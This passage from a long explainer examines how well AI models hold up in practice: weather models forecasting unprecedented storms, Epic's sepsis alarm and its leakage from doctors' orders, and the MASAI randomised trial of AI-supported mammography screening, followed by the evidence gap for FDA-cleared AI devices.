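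DeepMind's ensemble gets its spread from random numbers at every step, and training adjusts their effect to match real uncertainty, so the spread can be right even if the network would not amplify a tiny disturbance correctly. This answers the objection for ordinary forecasts but doesn't show that the model represents the underlying physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested whether four recent AI models reproduce the butterfly effect and how they transfer energy between large and small weather systems. It concludes that future models need better physical constraints to predict extreme weather reliably.

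### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A bigger concern for public safety is a storm unlike any in the records. To simulate this situation, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on global data from 1979 to 2015. They kept all the data for one version, removed all storms of Categories 3 to 5 (sustained winds of at least 178 km/h) for another, and removed these storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific for the rest. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms (at least 252 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

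The version trained without any strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms as much too weak. Yet all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather. A developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the problem, even with many thousands of forecasts.

The versions trained without strong storms from only one region had some success forecasting them there, so the network could apply what it had learned from storms elsewhere. A later study by Sun and colleagues found the same for rain. In April 2024, Dubai received about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, forecast the event accurately eight days ahead, which the researchers attribute to similar storms in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

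These experiments suggest that a storm unprecedented in one region is less of a problem for AI models than one unprecedented anywhere. DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on many Category 5 storms, so its success with Melissa doesn't show how it would handle a storm stronger than all of them. A physics-based model has errors too, but its equations don't depend on whether such a storm has happened before.

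In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based model with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on real record-breaking weather. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. AI forecasts can also be less accurate when weather behaves unusually without being unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns.

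All these AI models give a single forecast, which encourages blurring. Newer ensembles may do better. Alet and colleagues tested theirs on temperatures and winds above the 99.99th percentile for the place, month and time of day. Each of these categories contains only about 730 values from the 24 years between 1993 and 2016, so the threshold is practically the highest value on record for that period. Their model was as valuable as GenCast, another AI model, for temperature and more valuable for wind. This comparison doesn't settle whether ensembles have caught up with physics-based models on record-breaking weather.

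### Several models and a human forecaster

The NHC limits these risks by never relying on one model. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the NHC tested the AI models before using them in operational decisions. Its forecasters now consult them alongside physics-based models, partly because the two kinds make different errors. Averaging two forecasts that typically miss by 100 kilometres in unrelated directions reduces the typical miss to about 71 kilometres, but averaging doesn't help if both always miss by the same distance in the same direction. A large disagreement between models can also be a sign that a storm is hard to predict or is behaving in a way the AI models have not learned.

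Forecasters also keep the official forecast steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, Lowry reports that DeepMind's model had much smaller position errors than the NHC, but its forecasts at first shifted far more from run to run. The NHC gives up some accuracy to avoid such shifts, because officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. The forecast with the smallest average error can therefore be harder to act on.

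Human judgement has also helped in forecasting rapid strengthening, when a storm's winds increase by at least 56 km/h in a day. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts detected a larger share of these episodes than the models did. DeepMind's model was not available for most of that period, so this advantage may not last.

The NHC could not simply replace its physics-based models with AI ones, because DeepMind's model relies on physics-based forecasts. Weather stations, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps, which weather services fill by combining the observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. DeepMind trained its network on decades of global weather maps made this way, and each forecast starts from a new one.

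## The Epic sepsis alarm in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want an alarm that detects sepsis before their doctors do. Checking sepsis predictions against what happened is harder than checking weather forecasts, because experts disagree about how to define sepsis and doctors often begin treatment before anyone can be sure of the diagnosis.

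Epic Systems built such an alarm into its record-keeping software, which runs in more than half of US hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The first version is a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. It adds up weighted facts from the patient's record and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

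Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when University of Michigan researchers published what they called its first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals could switch on the alarm without first testing it on their own patients. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, describes one hospital that used the alerts while it was still collecting data on how well they worked.

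### Counting the alarms at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined the records of 27,697 adults who had stayed at the university's hospitals a total of 38,455 times in 2018 and 2019. The software had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alarm when it reached 6. They defined sepsis by criteria based on those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. Their counts give this table:

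| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm went off for 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 alarms, 843 were true, a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff would therefore have to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

That figure applies only if clinicians check each patient once. If they responded every time the score reached 6, they would need 109 checks to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

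Doctors had already recognised many of the 843 cases. Only 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 alarms, had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. Even this may overstate the benefit, because antibiotics can be late for reasons other than a missed diagnosis.

### What the area under the curve leaves out

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its documents, but Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 4 and 9, and three without it score 1, 3 and 5. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking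 gives 1.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common sepsis is, even though the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, does not. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of sepsis cases and doesn't go off for 80% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 patients of whom 70 have sepsis, it gives 56 true alarms and 186 false ones, so 23% of alarms are true (the positive predictive value). If only 10 have sepsis, it gives 8 true alarms and 198 false ones, and the positive predictive value falls to 4%, or about one true alarm in 25.

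A high score counts as a success in the AUC even if it comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, unless researchers exclude such scores.

### Predicting what doctors already suspected

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on these data learns to predict when doctors will act. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient appeared in the training data as healthy, although an alarm would be most useful for such patients.

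The model also used antibiotics as an input, which can cause what researchers call label leakage. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15 because of the order, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A study that counts every score before 1:00 would record a 45-minute warning, even though the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

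Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by testing the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and varying which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
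| Only those that also came before any order suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Before doctors placed any of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

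Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The test was also strict, since a doctor who orders a lactate test may not yet have decided to treat. But when Kamran and colleagues excluded only scores that came after orders for antibiotics or fluids, Epic's AUC was still 0.55.

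Studies elsewhere also found that the alarm came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. In another study, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher thresholds of 8 to 10.

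The model's failure had little to do with the number of its weights, one of Coveney and Highfield's main complaints about AI. A logistic regression is simple enough for an expert to examine each input and ask what it represents. That would have helped here, because an antibiotic order is an obvious sign that a doctor already suspects an infection.

### One formula in different hospitals

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. One likely reason is that many seriously ill patients have abnormal blood tests and vital signs even without sepsis, which makes it harder to identify the patients who have it.

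A hospital's patients can also change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Alerts rose sharply, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. This distribution shift increased the work for staff but didn't necessarily make the model worse at ranking patients by risk. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research in which the model's AUC was similar for patients with and without COVID-19. A hospital that monitors only the AUC could therefore miss a sudden rise in alerts.

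### When is an alarm worth answering?

In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, one of the researchers describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. If the model were calibrated in this sense, about 6 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would develop sepsis in that time. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that its calibration was poor. Poor calibration matters to a hospital that chooses a threshold based on how many checks its staff can make. If the true risk at a score of 6 were 2%, staff would have to check about 50 patients with that score to find one case, instead of the 17 they expected.

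Net benefit combines true and false alarms in one figure, using the decision threshold p, the lowest risk at which a check is worthwhile:

net benefit = true positives / patients − (false positives / patients) × p / (1 − p)

With a threshold of 10%, the odds p / (1 − p) are 1/9, so nine needless checks cancel out one detected case. In the Michigan table this gives 843 / 38,455 − (6,128 / 38,455) / 9 = 0.0042, which is as good as detecting 4.2 cases per 1,000 hospital stays with no false alarms. The alarm should also do better than both checking no one and checking everyone, since neither needs a model.

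| Decision threshold | Check no one | Check after an alarm | Check everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −17.9 | −167.0 |

(Net benefit per 1,000 hospital stays)

The alarm is the best of the three only for thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. The upper limit is the alarm's positive predictive value, and the lower limit is the rate of sepsis among patients without an alarm (1,709 / 31,484). The alarm therefore helps a hospital that is willing to check between 8 and 18 patients to find one case.

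In practice, though, doctors already find many of the cases without the alarm. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count as true positives, and the false alarms stay the same, the net benefit at a threshold of 10% is about −13 per 1,000. It becomes positive only below a threshold of 2.9%, which means the hospital is willing to check about 34 patients to find one case. Checking that many could still be reasonable if each check takes a nurse two minutes, since sepsis kills many patients, but not if each alarm interrupts a doctor or leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggested positive predictive value of 60%, which makes sense as a minimum only if false alarms do a lot of harm, for instance because staff start to ignore every alarm.

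### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers' low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. It also said that hospitals need to tune the system before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

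The best threshold does depend on who responds to the alarm, as Epic says. But the Michigan threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases missed at that threshold. The AUC of 0.63 summarizes performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold could not have improved it.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Its training uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. In the records, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor has ordered both a culture and antibiotics.

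*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four health systems that had retrained it and were already using it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a retrained version silently, without showing clinicians the scores, at Mass General Brigham in Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, also silently, at Tufts Medicine.

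| Hospitals | Patient encounters | AUC per encounter | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is better. At the same four health systems, the old one had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, positive predictive values of only 7% to 14%. The new version also did nearly as well on predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not drop when they excluded scores that came after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores before a lactate test. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version,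 compared with 95 using the new one.

The high AUCs partly reflect easy cases. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The results also depend on the definition of sepsis. For the same group of patients, Dutta and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under Medicare's definition and 5.9% under the CDC's. They found a net benefit only at low decision thresholds. Sepsis-3 may also set the onset too late to be a useful target for an alarm. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an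 average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured median warning times of 2 to 10 hours before that onset, so some alarms may have come after these clinicians would have wanted to treat.

Doctors' responses to a live alarm can also make it look more accurate. If the alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, the patient may then meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alarm would count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the rate of sepsis had not changed noticeably after the switch to the new version. The two silent tests avoid this problem.

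The alarm also looks worse when researchers judge every score instead of only the highest one in each hospital stay. At Tufts, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. For the lower figure, researchers compared patients at the same hour of their stay and counted only sepsis in the next eight hours. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts for a while so that staff are interrupted less. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm can silence a later, useful one. Wong, Currey and colleagues report higher AUCs for individual scores, from 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Retraining on local data and a less strict comparison may explain the difference.

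The four health systems also needed different thresholds to detect 60% of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or get far more false alarms.

### Do patients do better?

Even an accurate alarm helps patients only if staff respond and treat them sooner. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital system introduced alerts from Epic's model. They warn that staff may simply have diagnosed more mild cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If doctors diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 13%, but the number of deaths is still 20.

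The best-known positive result comes from a different system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins University researchers evaluated in five hospitals over two years. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes the study, which included more than 6,800 patients with sepsis. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had 19% lower mortality than the rest.

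The study was prospective, so it followed patients as clinicians used the system and measured deaths as well as accuracy, which makes it much more informative about patient care than a test on old records. But TREWS gave alerts for the patients in both groups, and nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis, with a 10% risk of death, and 100 have unusual symptoms, with a 20% risk. Suppose also that responding quickly has no effect. If clinicians quickly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the unusual ones, 13.3% of the quickly confirmed patients die, compared with 17.5% of the others, a relative difference of 24%.

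The researchers adjusted for differences in how patients presented and how ill they were, which reduces this problem but can't account for differences missing from the records. The bias could also go the other way, if clinicians responded fastest to the sickest patients. The study compares fast with slow responses to TREWS, so it doesn't directly measure how many lives a hospital would save by installing the system.

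A study with a stronger design supports Epic's original model, though for a more modest outcome. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran the randomised study in its emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that patients whose clinicians received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. This is consistent with the Michigan results, because the old model had an AUC of 0.77 in a later test in a similar setting, and most of the sepsis that emergency departments see began outside the hospital, which is easier to predict. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, MetroHealth's alerts also went to a team of pharmacists and physicians with an agreed procedure for responding. The study therefore tested the model and the team together,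 and a hospital that only switches on the alerts can't assume the same benefit.

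## AI in breast-cancer screening: evidence from a randomised trial

MetroHealth's sepsis study tested an alarm together with the staff who responded to it. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used the same randomised design to test AI in breast-cancer screening on more than 100,000 women. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast that can show a cancer before the woman has symptoms. Radiologists are in short supply, so MASAI tested whether software based on a neural network could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers. The researchers compared what happened to women screened with and without the software, so they didn't need to explain the network's weights.

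### One reader or two

The software, Transpara version 1.7, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and each score should apply to about a tenth of examinations (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

| Score | Radiologists | Help from the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | Score |
| 8–9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
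| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or more, the riskiest 1% | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding is obviously a false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but turned on the marks only at the end of their own reading. They made the final decision in every case.

In the MASAI trial, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and 172 declined to take part. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive assigned the woman at random to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results between the groups must come from the screening method or from chance. In the study of the sepsis alarm TREWS, by contrast, patients who got quick responses may have differed from those who got slow ones.

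The radiologists knew which group's mammograms they were reading, and this could have affected how carefully they read. But they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the best readers couldn't all choose the AI group.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines them with the earlier report.

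| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalled, but no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for screening without AI, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). It produced almost the same number of false positives and required 44% fewer readings.

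The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening, or within two years. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly after the mammogram. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept a rate of interval cancers with AI up to 20% above the usual rate. At the usual rate of 1.76 per 1,000 women, this allows one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women.

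The rate with AI was 1.55 per 1,000, or 0.88 times the usual rate. For such rare events, the 95% interval depends almost entirely on the number of cancers:

0.88 multiplied or divided by e^(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

The true effect of AI-supported screening could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just below the limit of 20% more (a ratio of 1.20), so AI-supported screening passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the 12% reduction as a benefit. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

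### Earlier detection or overdiagnosis?

Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, but chance may explain part of the gap. The usual screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers a round later, when treatment might have been harder. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman, who now has treatment she didn't need.

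Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, but small tumours would be expected in both cases. The counts by grade are mixed. There was no increase in the lowest-grade "in situ" cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

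The next screening round could help to show whether the extra cancers detected with AI were found earlier or overdiagnosed, but MASAI covered only one round. Earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group next time, so overdiagnosis is more likely if that group's excess persists.

The sensitivity of screening was 80.5% (338/420) with AI and 73.8% (262/355) without it. The same doubt applies to this comparison, because finding a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity.

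### What accuracy tests leave out

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran the trial's version of the software on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. It gave the top score of 10 to the examinations of 90 (45%) of the 200 women who later had an interval cancer. In MASAI, the reduction in interval cancers was 12%, which could have been due to chance and is well below the 45% that these scores might suggest is possible.

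Most women with a top score don't have cancer. In Norway, 11,963 examinations received a 10, and only 732 (6%) involved a cancer found at screening or within two years. Recalling all of these women would create far too many false alarms, so a radiologist has to decide which ones to recall. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%. Radiologists also can't confirm many interval cancers at screening, because they see no signs of cancer on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%.

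A trial measures the software, the radiologists and the workflow together, including any breakdowns. In MASAI, a software failure left 342 examinations without analysis. The usual two readers assessed these examinations, and the researchers still counted the women in the AI group. Larsen and colleagues excluded examinations without a score, which is reasonable when comparing scores but hides this kind of failure.

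Radiologists may also change how they work. The increase in detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the difference. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports interim figures compatible with anything from no increase to a 50% increase.

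The workflow probably also matters. Two earlier studies that added AI to screening in other ways found only 4–5% more cancers, although they also used different software. MASAI introduced the sorting by score and the marks on the images at the same time, so their separate contributions are unknown from this trial, and a clinic that adopts only the sorting can't assume it will find 29% more cancers.

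### Which parts of VVUQ does a trial replace?

The MASAI trial is a strong form of validation. It compared results with independent observations for a stated purpose, using a tolerance set in advance. It also tested what happens when people act on the predictions, evidence that was missing for the network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The trial provides the measured evidence that defenders of unexplained medical tools ask for. It quantifies uncertainty only for the average effect. It does not verify the software directly, although common programming errors would have made the results worse.

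Other scanners and populations remain largely untested. All the trial's mammograms came from one make of machine, most of the radiologists were experienced, and the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity. The distribution of scores can also differ between settings. In MASAI, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, compared with 10.1% in the Norwegian data, which came from another manufacturer's machines and from women aged 50 to 69. A clinic could therefore need 40% more second readings than the trial suggests. A programme that already uses only one radiologist would not save any second readings.

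The software also changes. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, had version 2.1 ready for clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the final results for version 1.7. Larsen and colleagues compared the two versions on the same examinations.

| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
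| 3,071 false positives | 774 | 963 |

The new version ranks examinations better overall, but not in every case. Of the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to the top score and 11 fell below it. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist instead of two would read those 11 women's examinations. The new version also gave the top score to more women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. This might lead to more false alarms, depending on how radiologists respond, which can't be determined from old examinations.

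Even a trial of this size can miss rare failures. If a fault never occurred among 53,043 women, its true rate is probably below 3 in 53,043, or about 1 in 17,700. Norway screens about 250,000 women a year, so such a fault could still affect up to 14 of them. Detection can also improve on average but worsen for one kind of cancer. AI-supported screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. The trial is too small to tell whether this difference is due to chance.

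A woman's score gives only the average risk among women with similar scores. In the Norwegian data, about 1 in 16 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about 1 in 860 with a score of 1 to 7. The score has no error bar, so a radiologist can't tell whether the network was trained on mammograms like the one being read.

### How rare is this kind of evidence?

Most medical AI has not been tested in such a trial. The review *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2026) tallies the evidence for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

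| Evidence | Devices |
|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 (0.9%) |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
| Patient-centred main outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 (0.2%) |

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, but only three of these had a linked trial.

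The researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality". They also collected trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages for the devices and searched PubMed for papers that cite those numbers. This method can miss a trial if the summary doesn't mention it, for example because a university started the trial after the device was cleared. It can also miss trials in other registries and companies' unpublished studies.

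The review seems to omit MASAI, even though Transpara has FDA clearance and the trial is in the US registry. It lists no trial carried out in a single country outside the United States. Including MASAI might not change the last row, because the review treats diagnostic accuracy as a substitute for patient outcomes, and interval cancers are a borderline case. Some of the counts may also be too high, since the review classifies four of the 34 trials as retrospective.

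Other counts are higher, but they also show that prospective evidence is uncommon. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA's summaries for 691 devices and found prospective data for 53 (8%) and randomised trials for six. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 9% of devices had a formal clinical trial, 69% had only tests on existing data and 23% reported no clinical testing. Manufacturers bring most devices to the US market by showing that they are similar enough to an existing one. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out, a lack of published trials doesn't show that a device is unsafe or ineffective. Abulibdeh and colleagues also didn't compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, so the gap may be common to medical devices in general.

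### Should every tool need a trial?

The best argument for requiring trials is that accuracy on old data poorly predicts what happens in use. Hundreds of hospitals had Epic's sepsis model before researchers outside the company showed how many cases it missed. In screening, the software's scores on old mammograms suggested a much larger fall in interval cancers than the MASAI trial found. Companies also have little reason to run a trial if they can sell a device without one.

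Trials are slow, however. MASAI took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to reporting the final results. Britain's much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), had a long delay before it began. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start in April, but it launched in November 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Waiting can harm patients if a tool works. At MASAI's rates, the software could help find about 140 more cancers in every 100,000 women screened, though some of these may be harmless.

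Cost is a weaker objection to a trial for a national programme than for a small company. EDITH has a budget of £10 million, or about £15 for each of the 660,000 women it plans to include. A company with one product might be unable to pay that much in total. A trial would also be out of proportion for software that only measures an organ on a scan, if a doctor can easily check the result.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: tests on varied existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. These fixed minimums don't suit every tool. At MASAI's rates, only about three of 2,000 women would have interval cancers, far too few to compare two methods. A sepsis alarm trial of the same size could provide much more information, because sepsis is more common.

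*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read the same mammograms. Each woman serves as her own comparison, so this design can compare detection with fewer women than a randomised trial. But it can't show how many interval cancers would occur if AI replaced one of the radiologists, because both radiologists still read every woman's mammograms.

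Researchers can also observe AI in routine use without randomising anyone, as in Germany's *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, and it also rose in MASAI. In such non-randomised studies, though, the better clinics may be the first to adopt AI, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

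Randomisation can require few extra resources when it is part of routine care, as in MASAI, where the image archive assigned the women to groups and the cancer registry supplied many of the outcomes. EDITH extends this approach to several AI tools in one trial. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, each of about 30 centres receives one approved tool at random. Each clinic day is then randomly assigned to standard screening or to one of two AI groups, so every tool is compared with the usual readers at the same centre. The University of Warwick, which runs the trial, lists detection and recall as its main outcomes and plans to follow the women for four more years.

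If a tool has already passed a trial, a new version of it may not need another trial. A screening programme can first run both versions on stored mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did, and adjust the threshold if too many women receive the top score. It can then use the new version on randomly chosen days and compare recalls and detected cancers between the two versions within months. Interval cancers would still take about two years to count, so the programme would have to start using the new version before it knew their rate.

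## How medicine regulators judge whether a model is credible enough

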